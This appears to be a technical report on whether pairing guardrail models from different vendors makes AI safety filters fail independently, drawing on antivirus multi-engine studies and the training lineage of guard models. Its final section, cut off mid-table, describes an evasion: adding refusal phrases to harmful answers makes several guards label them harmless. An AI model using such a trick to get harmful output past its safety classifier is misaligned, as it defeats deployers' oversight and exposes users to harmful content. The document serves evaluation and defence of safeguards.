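# Third-party guardrail models: does mixing vendors make AI safeguards fail independently?

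## What guard products are and what a second one could add

A guard model is a separate model that labels a chatbot's prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Companies that offer chatbots to the public use one to block, for example, requests for bomb-making instructions or answers that contain them. The company that runs the chatbot (the deployer) often gets its guard from someone else. It can download an open model such as Meta's Llama Guard and run it on its own machines, or it can pay for a content-safety service that receives the text and returns a label.

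Some deployers add a second guard from a different vendor and expect it to catch what the first one misses. This works only if the two guards tend to miss different things, which using different vendors doesn't guarantee.

### Where a guard sits and what it returns

A guard can check the user's prompt before the assistant receives it, the assistant's answer before the user receives it, or both. Meta's model card *Llama Guard 4 12B* gives the case for each position. Checking the prompt stops unsafe content before the assistant has produced anything. Checking the answer lets the assistant handle a harmful request itself, and many such requests get a harmless refusal that there is no reason to block. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering prompts cut safety violations more than filtering answers did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more. Meta warns that other deployers may see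 different results.

A guard model receives a user prompt and, optionally, the assistant's answer, which it judges in the context of the prompt, according to Mozilla.ai's developer documentation page *Llama Guard*. It also receives its harm taxonomy, the list of harm categories that it looks for. Llama Guard's has fourteen, from violent crimes to the abuse of code interpreters. The guard then generates a few words of text, either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes such as S9 (indiscriminate weapons). The first Llama Guard set this pattern in 2023, and most later guards follow it, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026).

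Formats differ, though. IBM's Granite Guardian checks text against one criterion at a time and returns "yes" if the text meets it, according to Mozilla.ai's companion page *GraniteGuardian*. The criterion usually describes a violation, so "yes" usually means unsafe. A deployer who runs both Llama Guard and Granite Guardian has to convert their outputs to the same two labels before comparing them.

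### Open models, hosted services and resellers

Anyone who accepts the licence can download an open guard model. Llama Guard 4, from 2025, is still Meta's current general guard. The menu beside Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page listed it in August 2026, with no successor. Google's ShieldGemma 2 judges images and is not a newer edition of the text guard ShieldGemma. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page shows that the current product for text is the first ShieldGemma, which comes in three sizes (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and is built on Gemma 2, a language model from 2024.

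IBM updates its guard faster. It released Granite Guardian 4.1 in April 2026, and the listing on Ollama, a site for downloading open models, compares it with version 3.3. With the reasoning mode off, the new version scores slightly lower on a set of safety benchmarks (0.79 against 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms). On a test of judging whether text meets several written constraints at once, its score rises from 0.458 to 0.844. These tests show no gain in harm detection, so a deployer who wants that has no obvious reason to upgrade quickly.

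The current version of NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, version 3, is an 8-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in September 2025. One variant, described in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), checks an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) as the assistant produces it, so the system can cut the answer off midway. WildGuard, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, remains common in research, partly because the institute also released the training data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, is a different type of guard that judges text by rules the deployer writes.

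Large cloud and AI companies offer content-safety services, including OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Google's Model Armor. Smaller specialists such as Lakera sell guards too. Customers usually cannot inspect the models behind these products or their training data, and often cannot tell which model is running. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of systems that supervise language models, lists the open guards it tested by exact model name, such as "Llama-Guard-4-12B", but lists Microsoft's service by the name of a function, "analyze-text", and Lakera's as "default policy". Someone repeating the test a year later could find the same Llama Guard, but could not use the name "analyze-text" to request the same Microsoft model.

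Resellers host guards that other companies made. *BELLS-O* lists developer and provider in separate columns for this reason. It tested Meta's Llama Guard 4 through Together AI, a company that runs open models for customers. NVIDIA makes its own guard but also hosts Llama Guard 4 and IBM's Granite Guardian, the latter in a version well behind 4.1. Its pages *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* and *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B* both carry a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model. A deployer who buys one guard from Together AI and another from NVIDIA could therefore pay twice for Llama Guard 4.

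### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

*Llama Guard 3 8B*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue, explains how to use the probability that the guard assigns to the first token of its verdict as a score for "unsafe" and compare it with a threshold. If a message scores 0.4, the system lets it through with a threshold of 0.5 but blocks it with a threshold of 0.3. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (harmful items that the guard labels safe) but increases false alarms (harmless items that it labels unsafe), and raising it does the opposite.

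Some products don't expose the score. Mozilla.ai's software for Llama Guard 3, for instance, returns only the verdict and the category codes. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the paper behind Google's image guard, lists the lack of an adjustable threshold as a fault of existing classifiers, because applications differ in how much risk they can tolerate. A children's tutor and a tool for crime novelists, for example, can tolerate very different amounts (these examples are not from the paper).

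Qwen3Guard shows how much such a setting can change a guard's results. It has three labels: safe, unsafe and controversial, the last for content whose harm depends on context. The deployer decides whether to let controversial items through, so the guard in effect has a threshold with two positions. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested both on 79,331 English prompts, of which 43,393 were unsafe. Qwen3Guard missed 53% of the unsafe prompts when controversial counted as safe, and 16% when it counted as unsafe. The stricter setting also lowered precision, the share of flagged prompts that really were unsafe, from 89% to 69%. The paper's counts imply that the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from about 7% to about 46%, a larger change than the drop in precision suggests.

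The harmless prompts behind that last figure all came from one collection, where a prompt counted as "safe" if its automatic toxicity score was 0.5 or less, so many were probably borderline. A deployer whose users mostly ask about delivery times should see far fewer false alarms.

The same benchmark covers the other open guards, with Qwen3Guard in its stricter setting. The miss rates come from Harsh and colleagues, and the false-alarm rates are calculated from the recall and precision they report.

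| Guard tested | Maker | Base model | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Alibaba | Qwen3 | 16% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 | 23% | 31% |
| WildGuard 7B | Allen Institute for AI | Mistral 7B | 26% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian 8B (a version before 4.1) | IBM | Granite | 31% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Google | Gemma 2 | 55% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Meta | Llama 4 | 67% | 11% |

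Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by misses and recommend Qwen3Guard. But guards with more misses mostly have fewer false alarms, so the ranking probably reflects how readily each guard labels text unsafe more than how well it separates harmful text from harmless. The guards do also differ in accuracy, since Nemotron has both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than WildGuard. Harsh and colleagues similarly suggest that the makers of larger guards may have tuned them to avoid false alarms.

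The test set matters as much as the threshold. On Meta's own English test, Llama Guard 4 misses 31% of harmful items, with 11% false alarms. Harsh and colleagues found the same false alarm rate but more than twice the miss rate. Meta tested the guard on answers in the categories it was trained to detect, and weighted each category equally. Harsh and colleagues tested it on prompts, a large share of which were profanity and harassment. Neither figure is wrong, because a miss rate describes a guard at one threshold on one set of items. Two vendors' published rates are usually not directly comparable because they come from different tests.

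### What the second guard can catch

If a deployer runs two guards and blocks whatever either one flags, a harmful item gets through only if both miss it. The second guard can therefore help only on harmful items the first one misses, and it may miss many of those even if its miss rate over all harmful items is low.

The share of harmful items that both guards miss is the joint miss rate. Many people would estimate it by multiplying: if one guard misses 20% and the other 30%, together they should miss 6%. This assumes that a miss by the first guard makes a miss by the second no more likely. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, advice to stack safeguards usually rests on that assumption without a measurement to support it. They give the formula that replaces it. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two miss rates:

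joint miss rate = p₁·p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

Here φ (phi) is the miss correlation. For each guard, a column records a 1 for every harmful item it misses and a 0 for every one it catches, and φ is the ordinary correlation between the two columns. The formula is exact because it follows from the definition of correlation. The rate at which both columns show a 1 equals the product of their separate rates plus their covariance, the amount by which they move together. That covariance is φ times the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a column of ones and zeros is √(p(1−p)), where p is the guard's miss rate.

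Now take 1,000 harmful items and the guards that miss 20% and 30%. The square root comes to 0.183. The first guard alone lets 200 items through. If φ is zero, the second guard catches 140 of those 200 and 60 get past both. If φ is 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.183, or about 15.2%. Some 152 items get past both guards and the second one has caught only 48, about a third of the 140 that the deployer was counting on. It still misses just 30% of all harmful items, exactly as its vendor promised. But it misses 76% of the ones that the first guard let through. (The 0.5 is for illustration. What real pairs of guards score is a matter for measurement.)

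| Miss correlation φ | Joint miss rate | Extra items caught, per 1,000 | Share of the expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 140 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 10.6% | 94 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 15.2% | 48 | 35% |
| 0.76 (the ceiling) | 20.0% | 0 | 0% |

The table stops at 0.76 because φ cannot go higher for this pair. Two columns correlate perfectly only if they are identical, and a column with 200 ones cannot be identical to a column with 300. The overlap is greatest when the second guard misses all 200 items that the first misses, plus 100 more. The joint miss rate is then 20%, so φ is (0.20 − 0.06) / 0.183, or about 0.76, and the second guard catches nothing that the first misses. A correlation of 0.5 is about two thirds of this maximum, so it destroys about two thirds of the gain. For two guards that each miss 20%, the maximum would be 1, and the same 0.5 would destroy half the gain. Alotaibi and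 Ahmed therefore warn against comparing φ across pairs with different miss rates without first adjusting for the maximum.

When φ is negative, the two guards miss the same item less often than they would if their misses were independent. If φ were about −0.33 in the example, they would never miss the same item, so nothing would get through. It would be unwise to plan on this.

The joint miss rate of two guards is best compared with the miss rate of the better guard alone, even if the deployer already owns the weaker one. Suppose the deployer's current guard misses 30% and the new one misses 20%. Even at the ceiling, where the weaker guard misses everything the stronger one misses, adding the new guard lowers the miss rate from 30% to 20%. The deployer could have had that whole improvement by replacing the first guard with the second, so none of it comes from combining vendors.

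### Why misses overlap, and what the formula leaves out

Guards can miss the same items even when they have nothing in common. Suppose half of the 1,000 harmful items are blunt and half are heavily disguised. The first guard misses 5% of the blunt items and 35% of the disguised ones, for an average of 20%. The second misses 10% and 50%, for an average of 30%. Suppose also that the guards' misses are independent within each half. Both guards then miss 0.5% of the blunt items and 17.5% of the disguised ones, or 9% overall, compared with the 6% expected if their misses were independent across all the items. The resulting miss correlation of about 0.16 comes entirely from some items being harder than others.

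Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, traces this argument to Eckhardt and Lee, who made it about software, and to an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 independently written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem studies AI systems that write, defend and test software, and worries that shared training data or a shared base model adds to the overlap in failures that difficult inputs already cause. He proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. In the example with φ at 0.5, that ratio is about 2.5, so a deployer who had multiplied the two miss rates would see about 2.5 times as much harmful content get through as planned.

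The formula requires both guards to judge the same items. If one checks prompts and the other checks answers, the item has to be the whole exchange, and a miss is a harmful exchange that the guard let pass. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out another limit: when safeguards run in sequence, one that rewrites the prompt changes what the next one receives. Guards that only attach a label don't have this problem.

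The formula covers only misses, but blocking whatever either guard flags can also increase false alarms. If each guard flags 5% of harmless messages, the pair flags 5% when both flag the same messages and 10% when they never overlap. So the differences that help two guards catch more harmful messages can also make them block more harmless ones. Deployers could therefore test a second guard more strictly than by checking whether it catches anything new. They could lower the first guard's threshold until it alone raises as many false alarms as the pair would, then compare how many harmful messages each arrangement misses.

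### Four things that a vendor's name may not bring

"Independent" can mean at least four things when a deployer says that a second vendor will make the safeguards independent, and buying that vendor's product can provide any of them without the others.

A guard from a second vendor may have a different base model, different training data and different sources for its labels, but a new name is weak evidence that it does. *Opir* (2026) notes that NVIDIA made its first guard, Aegis, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama Guard. Ghanem separates six ways in which two AI systems can share their origins, and by his account, using a different vendor removes one of them and part of another. The systems' public training data usually still overlaps.

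A second guard may also use a different harm taxonomy. None of Llama Guard 4's fourteen categories covers profanity, and in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues it flagged 12% of the profane prompts, while Nemotron flagged 85%. Adding Nemotron would catch most of the profanity that Llama Guard 4 misses. This helps only if the deployer wants to block profanity, and it is weak evidence of how the two guards compare on the harms that both makers set out to detect.

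Most people think of a second guard's contribution as making different errors on the harms that both taxonomies include, and φ measures this when the test items cover only those harms. A different lineage is a reason to hope for different errors, but no model card can establish that they occur.

Guards can also differ in who runs the servers, who decides when the model changes, and who can withdraw it. A deployer who gets Llama Guard 4 from two resellers will see the same errors from both, but their outages will be separate. Two unrelated guards hosted on one cloud platform could make different errors but go down together.

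A deployer can check the four in roughly this order. Lineage and taxonomy come first because, at least for open guards, checking them only requires reading. Comparing errors requires running labelled items through both guards, then repeating the test under attack and in the languages users write in. Last, the deployer has to monitor operations for as long as the contract lasts.

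## What antivirus scanning with many engines showed

The closest precedent for combining guard models from several vendors is combining antivirus engines. An antivirus engine labels a file as malicious or clean, and many companies sell one. Researchers have run dozens of engines on the same files to see how much the extra ones catch. The extra engines caught a lot more malware, but much less than they would have if engines missed files independently. Some engines with different brand names gave almost identical labels.

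### How a multi-engine scanner works

The best-known scanner is VirusTotal, a website owned by Google. A user uploads a file, engines from more than 70 security companies scan it, and the site lists each engine's label. The user then has to turn the list into one decision. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), surveyed 115 research papers that relied on VirusTotal. Fifty of them counted a file as malicious if at least one engine flagged it, the same rule as blocking a message when either of two guards flags it.

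*CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008) turned this kind of scanning into automatic protection for computers on a university campus. A small program on each computer intercepts every attempt to run a file and computes its fingerprint. If the system has already checked an identical file, it reuses the result. Otherwise the program sends the file to a central server, which examines it with ten antivirus engines and two tools that run the file in isolation and record what it does. The server combines the results and sends back an instruction to run or block the file. Administrators choose how many engines must flag a file before the server blocks it.

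### How much the extra engines caught

Oberheide and colleagues tested the ten antivirus engines on 7,220 malware samples collected over the year to November 2007. They updated every engine's signatures (the patterns it uses to recognise known malware) the day after collection ended. The table gives the average share of samples detected for each number of engines, taken over all possible combinations of that many engines.

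| Engines run together | Samples up to three months old | Samples up to a week old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| 2 | 87.7% | 77.6% |
| 3 | 92.0% | 84.8% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 94.8% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 96.7% | 94.4% |

On the newest samples the second engine adds 18 percentage points, the third adds 7 and the tenth adds less than half a point.

Individual engines varied widely around these averages. The best single engine, Kaspersky's, detected 78.6% of the week-old samples, slightly more than the average pair. So someone with an average engine would have done about as well by switching to Kaspersky as by adding a second engine at random. The best set of three engines detected 93.6%, but the worst detected only 69.1%, less than Kaspersky alone.

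The paper's figures can be used to calculate what these gains would have been if the engines' misses were independent, a comparison the paper doesn't make. With independent misses, the average pair would have missed about 16% of week-old samples, rather than the 22% it did miss. The difference grows quickly with more engines. Multiplying all ten miss rates predicts that about 1 sample in 18,000 would get past every engine, but about 1 in 18 did. Some samples may have been broken files that engines had no reason to flag, though this could hardly account for a thousandfold difference. A simpler explanation is that very new malware is hard for every vendor to detect because few of them have seen it yet.

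The gain from adding a second engine also depends on which engine the buyer already has. Oberheide and colleagues measured the effect of adding ClamAV, a free engine that detected 47% of the week-old samples by itself. It raised Avast's detection rate by 24.6 points, close to the 28 points expected if the two engines missed samples independently. It raised Kaspersky's by only 2.3 points, compared with about 10 expected under independence. The formula for the joint miss rate gives a miss correlation of about 0.15 for ClamAV and Avast and about 0.38 for ClamAV and Kaspersky.

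CloudAV also shows how voting can limit false alarms. Oberheide and colleagues collected 12 harmless files that at least one engine had flagged, including printer drivers and password recovery tools. When they required two engines to agree, 5 of the 12 false alarms remained, and detection over the full year of samples fell from 97.7% to 96.3%. When they required four, no false alarms remained and detection was 93.9%. (Twelve files picked because they had caused trouble can't show how often false alarms occur.)

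Requiring several of ten antivirus engines to agree causes few extra misses, because most malware triggers several of them. Requiring two guards to agree causes many more, because the pair misses everything that either guard misses. Guards that independently miss 20% and 30% of attacks would together miss 44%.

### Pairs and larger sets on other samples

Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, used more engines and better-filtered samples. They collected 1,599 malware files between February and August 2008 from honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attacks. They dropped files that would not run, then sent each remaining file to 32 engines through VirusTotal every day for about a month.

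Of the 496 possible pairs of engines, 163 missed malware less often than the best single engine. Only 31 pairs include that engine, so at least 132 pairs did better without including it. But the improvement was tiny in absolute terms, because the best engine missed only about 13 times in some 48,000 checks. Customers with a middling engine could have gained much more from adding a second one.

Pairing two weak engines usually did not produce a strong pair. Gashi and colleagues identified six engines with miss rates between 23% and 98%. Of the 15 possible pairs of these engines, 14 still missed more than 10% of the time. Among the 14 strongest engines, about half of the pairs missed nothing.

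Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, extended the analysis of the same samples to larger sets of engines. They first removed the six weakest engines, because no sensible administrator would buy them and including them would exaggerate the benefit of combining products. None of the remaining 26 engines caught every sample alone, but about 25% of pairs did, as did 52% of sets of three, 73% of sets of four and every set of 15.

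A repeat with newer malware gave smaller gains. *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) tested 922 samples from August 2012 and kept the best 35 of 42 engines. Fewer than 12% of pairs and 24% of sets of three caught every sample. Sets needed six engines before more than half of them caught every sample, compared with three in the earlier study. Some malware got past 31 engines on the same day.

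These results show that the benefit of adding a second product, measured on one collection of attacks, may not hold for the next. They don't mean that pairs had become half as useful, because "caught everything" is a strict measure that a set of products fails with a single miss. None of the three studies included harmless files, so they can't show how many false alarms came with the extra detections.

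### Separate brands with the same labels

Zhu and colleagues found more direct evidence that engines depend on each other. They had VirusTotal rescan 14,423 files every day for 13 months, compared the labels of 65 engines, and grouped engines whose labels changed in nearly the same way at nearly the same time. Sixteen engines fell into five groups. The largest group contained six brands: GData, ESET-NOD32, BitDefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan. On average, two engines from this group had almost identical label histories on about 98% of the files. Counting each group as one engine leaves 54 separate engines, or fewer if weaker dependence also counts.

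Ownership and licensing explain some of the groups. ZoneAlarm uses Kaspersky's engine, and AVG and Avast merged into one company in 2016. Antivirus companies routinely licensed each other's engines, and they also exchanged malware samples and sent suspicious files to VirusTotal, according to a 2015 news report carried by Lincoln Daily News. The cause is less clear for other groups, such as the one containing Microsoft, Cyren and McAfee, which were separate companies. Similar labels across all files don't necessarily mean that engines miss the same malware, since many of the files were probably harmless. But engines with nearly identical label histories can't differ much in their mistakes.

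Zhu and colleagues also found engines that often changed a label within a week of another engine making the same change. One of them was F-Secure, which earlier researchers had picked as especially trustworthy. One engine may have been copying the other, or both companies may have received the same sample and analysed it separately.

Kaspersky tried to separate these explanations in 2010. It made 20 harmless programs, deliberately added false detections for ten of them to its own engine, and uploaded the files to VirusTotal. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a post on rival vendor ESET's blog, relays Kaspersky's claim that up to 14 other vendors flagged the falsely labelled files within ten days. Several of them flagged only one or two of the files, so the 14 vendors cannot all have copied every false detection.

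Later accounts differ on the details. Krebs on Security (2015) describes a German computer magazine creating ten files, whereas Kaspersky's statement in SecurityWeek gives the number as 20. Kaspersky had an interest in the result because it was publicly complaining about copycats at the time. But the head of Dr.Web, its main Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security that his company had also experimented with ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted rivals' detections. *Automated false positives*, by Panda Security, another competitor, acknowledges doubts about Kaspersky's aims but calls the spread of false detections an industry-wide problem.

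Copying helps every vendor detect new malware sooner, but it makes a second engine less useful because the first already has many of its detections. It also undermines voting. CloudAV's rule that four engines must agree would have blocked Kaspersky's harmless files if three other engines had copied its label. Copying also lets attackers mislead many products from one place. Kaspersky told SecurityWeek that in 2012 an unknown party uploaded bad files to VirusTotal and caused several false-detection incidents.

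Engines can share false alarms without copying each other. Zhu and colleagues produced 80 harmless files by obfuscating two ordinary programs, a text editor and a sorting program. Obfuscation scrambles a program's code to make it hard for people to read. Legitimate companies use it to protect their software, but malware authors also use it to hide. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the 80 files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. Many engines had apparently learned to treat obfuscation as a sign of malware. Guards from unrelated vendors could similarly flag the same harmless questions because they contain alarming words.

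### Where guards differ from antivirus engines

Researchers can usually check whether a file is malware by running it. Gashi and colleagues did this for every sample, and Zhu and colleagues confirmed that their test ransomware encrypted files. One exception was PsExec, a remote-control tool that several of CloudAV's engines flagged on the campus network, where an administrator was using it for routine work. But researchers can't run a piece of text to check whether it is harmful, and people often disagree about whether a message is harmful.

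Mislabeled test items can distort measurements of overlap. Suppose two guards independently miss 20% and 30% of truly harmful items, and 5% of the test items labeled harmful are actually harmless. Both guards correctly let the harmless items through, but each one is counted as a shared miss. The measured correlation between the guards' misses is then about 0.13, even though their real errors are unrelated. A deployer should therefore read the items both guards missed before attributing the overlap to the guards.

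Another difference is that many antivirus misses last only until the vendor obtains the sample and writes a signature for it. Oberheide and colleagues found that McAfee took about 48 days on average to detect the samples it eventually detected. A customer with several engines is protected as soon as the fastest vendor reacts, and Bishop and colleagues count this shorter exposure as a separate benefit of combining engines. VirusTotal's engines receive updates daily, and two thirds of the label changes that Zhu and colleagues recorded coincided with an update.

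An open guard model stays the same until its maker releases a new version, which can take a year or more, as with Llama Guard 4. If two such guards miss the same request today, both will miss it tomorrow. So the part of the antivirus gain that came from vendors reacting at different speeds mostly won't carry over to guards. Those different speeds probably explain a good deal of the extra detection on week-old samples, where the second engine added the most. Unlike a plain signature, a guard can detect harmful requests that weren't in its training data. Its misses depend less on which samples a vendor has already seen and more on how the model classifies difficult text, and guards trained in similar ways may classify it similarly.

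Extra engines in CloudAV also needed less computing than extra guards are likely to need. Computers in one campus lab started programs about 615,000 times in a month, but they ran only 1,300 different programs, so the server could reuse a stored result over 99% of the time. Chatbot users rarely send exactly the same message, so each guard has to check nearly every one. This also makes false alarms harder to correct. A CloudAV administrator could put a harmless file on an approved list in minutes, and it would stay approved, but approving a chatbot message doesn't help the next user who words the question differently.

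### What carries over to choosing guards

Counting families instead of brands also applies directly to guardrail models. A company that ran GData, Emsisoft and BitDefender paid three vendors for what Zhu and colleagues' data suggest was close to one engine. Guardrail models belong to the same family if they share a lineage, and a deployer has to look past the brand names to trace it.

Testing on fresh samples matters as much. In CloudAV, the average engine detected 82% of the full year's malware but only 52% of samples a day old, so a test on familiar malware would have greatly overstated how well a single engine caught new threats. Public collections of harmful prompts carry a similar risk because guard makers may have trained on them. A deployer gets a better test by writing new items after both guards are released. Those items also need to differ substantially from each other. In the honeypot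 collection, 1,054 of the 1,599 files belonged to only 81 malware families, and 1,000 rewordings of 80 harmful requests would similarly be closer to 80 tests than to 1,000.

Labels can also spread between guards when one developer trains a guard on labels that another company's model produced. Agreement on obviously harmful messages is weak evidence of this, since any two competent guards will agree on those. Kaspersky's test was informative because a proper examination of its ten files would have found nothing to flag. A deployer can run a similar test by sending both guards a few hundred plainly harmless messages and reading the ones that both flag. If the guards make the same strange mistakes, they may have learned from the same labels or only picked up the same shortcut, and it is worth finding out which before paying for the second guard.

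## Tracing the base models, labels and datasets behind a guard

Researchers needed 13 months of daily scans to show that GData and BitDefender gave almost the same antivirus labels. With open guards, a deployer can often find this kind of connection by reading the makers' papers and model cards, which describe how each guard was built. A guard's lineage record consists of notes on its base model, training data and labels. Comparing two records can show that the guards have more in common than their brand names suggest, but it gives much weaker evidence that they will make different errors.

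### How to fill in a lineage record

The maker of a guard usually starts from a general language model (the base model) and trains it further on examples with safe or unsafe labels. The record needs five entries:

1. The base model, with its exact version and size.
2. The training datasets, with their versions, and where each one got its prompts and answers.
3. Who or what chose the labels. If another model chose them, they are teacher labels.
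4. Any training text that a model wrote, such as prompts, answers, translations or explanations, and which model wrote it.
5. Whatever the maker has not disclosed. For a content-safety service, this is usually almost everything.

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports most of these details for its own guard. The base model is Mistral 7B, and the training set, WildGuardTrain, has 86,759 items. GPT-4 wrote many of the prompts, while GPT-3.5 and several open models wrote most of the answers. GPT-4 then labelled the prompts and answers, and people checked a sample of 500 items. GPT-4's labels matched the majority human judgement on 92% of items for whether the prompt was harmful, but on only 82% for whether the answer was. Some of the mismatch reflects ordinary disagreement between people. The rest consists of GPT-4's errors, which any other guard trained on the same labels may also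 learn.

Another 9,491 items are prompts that people wrote for older datasets, and 1,888 come from real chats. OpenAI's moderation service labelled the real chats, so this guard, though very open, still relies partly on a system that outsiders can't inspect.

Second-hand descriptions of a guard's origins can be wrong. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the labels in four reused datasets, including WildGuardTrain, as mainly human. But GPT-4 labelled most of WildGuardTrain, so the dataset's own paper is the better source. Papers can also disagree because they used different releases of the same guard. This may be why *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) gives Mistral 7B as the base of MD-Judge, whereas Harsh and colleagues give InternLM2.

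### Where brands share ancestors

The table gives short records for nine guards. Those for Nemotron Safety Guard, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard describe older versions.

| Guard | Maker | Base model | Training text | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Mistral 7B | WildGuardTrain | Mostly GPT-4 |
| GuardReasoner | National University of Singapore and others | Llama 3.1 (8B), Llama 3.2 (1B, 3B) | WildGuardTrain, Aegis 1.0, BeaverTails, ToxicChat | Same as in those datasets |
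| DynaGuard | University of Maryland, Capital One | Qwen3 | DynaBench, WildGuardMix, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, ToxicChat | GPT-4o for DynaBench, otherwise same as in those datasets |
| Aegis, first version | NVIDIA | Llama Guard 7B | Aegis 1.0 | People |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v2 | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 8B | Aegis 2.0 | People, with three models for some answers |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | Unreleased | Undisclosed |
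| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen3 | 1.19 million examples, sources not itemised | People and Qwen models |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | IBM | Granite 3.0 | HH-RLHF prompts with new answers, synthetic text | People for the HH-RLHF part |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma 2 | Text from Gemini, HH-RLHF | People |

Llama 3.1 8B is the base of guards from NVIDIA, Meta and the GuardReasoner team. Qwen3 is the base of Qwen3Guard and DynaGuard, and *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of guards, reports that YuFeng-XGuard is also built on it. A deployer who pairs two guards from the same group is using the same base model in both.

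Guards with different base models can also share training data. WildGuard, GuardReasoner and DynaGuard start from Mistral, Llama and Qwen respectively, but WildGuard's training set, WildGuardTrain, supplied 68% of GuardReasoner's 127,544 training examples. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (*DynaGuard*, 2025) first trained their guard on 80,000 examples, half from their own dataset, DynaBench, and half from WildGuardMix (which contains WildGuardTrain), BeaverTails, ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0. They also reused the explanations that GPT-4o had written of the correct labels for GuardReasoner. GPT-4o labelled DynaBench as well.

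People labelled both BeaverTails and ToxicChat, but models wrote the answers they labelled. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) reports that the BeaverTails answers came from Alpaca 7B, which was trained on data from OpenAI models. The ToxicChat answers came from Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. A guard trained on these datasets therefore learned human judgements about text mostly in one style, and it may handle other styles less well.

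Aegis 2.0, which Ghosh and colleagues made at NVIDIA, has the most complicated history of the four reused sets. At least three people judged each conversation as a whole. When they judged it unsafe, the harm might have been only in the prompt, so three language models voted on whether the answer was harmful too. Ghosh and colleagues couldn't use WildGuard for this because of its licence, so they chose the models and their instructions by how closely the resulting labels matched WildGuard's. GPT-4 had labelled most of WildGuard's training data, so GPT-4's judgements indirectly influenced the choice of models, although none of its labels went into the dataset.

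The most widely shared source is Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset that supplied prompts for WildGuardTrain, Aegis 2.0, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. Aegis 1.0 also drew on Anthropic's prompts, and GuardReasoner and DynaGuard got some through the datasets they reused. The only guards in the table without a known link to these prompts are Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose makers don't list their sources.

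Shared prompts are probably less of a problem than shared labels. For *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) paired HH-RLHF prompts with new answers from IBM's Granite models and from Mixtral, a Mistral model, and had three people label each pair. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes labelling 10,500 training examples, most of them written by Gemini, by a majority vote of three raters. The two guards were trained on some of the same requests, but with labels from different people.

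Qwen3Guard's training data depends heavily on other Qwen models. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Qwen models wrote unsafe answers for the training set, voted on the labels of unlabelled examples and translated text into 15 more languages. The team then used another Qwen model as the teacher when correcting labelling errors. It reports that the voted labels matched human ones with an F1 score above 0.9. That still leaves room for mistakes that several Qwen models share, which voting can't remove. In theory, a guard with another base and human labels, such as ShieldGemma, looks like a better choice to pair with Qwen3Guard than DynaGuard does.

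A lineage record also shows which public tests to avoid. Harsh and colleagues' benchmark had 27,186 BeaverTails items before filtering, the same number that Liu and colleagues used to train GuardReasoner. If these are the same items, GuardReasoner had already trained on about a quarter of the benchmark's unsafe prompts.

### A weakness that followed the training data

The clearest evidence that shared data can lead to shared failures comes from guards that check answers. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined the labels in WildGuardMix and in GuardReasoner's training set. Of the 21,286 answers to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In GuardReasoner's set, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

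Most of these labels are probably correct, since a plain refusal is harmless. But an answer can contain refusal wording and still provide harmful content. A guard trained on almost no such answers labelled harmful may learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety.

Feng and colleagues tested this by adding short refusal phrases to harmful answers while leaving the harmful content unchanged. They tried three phrases on each answer and recorded a failure if any of them changed a guard's correct verdict to "unharmful". They then repeated the test with three sentences that weren't refusals, because adding any text can change some verdicts. The main test used 282 harmful answers and nine guards from six families.

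| Guard | Training data | Failures with refusal phrases | Failures with other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | Mostly WildGuardMix | 21.7% | 5.0% |
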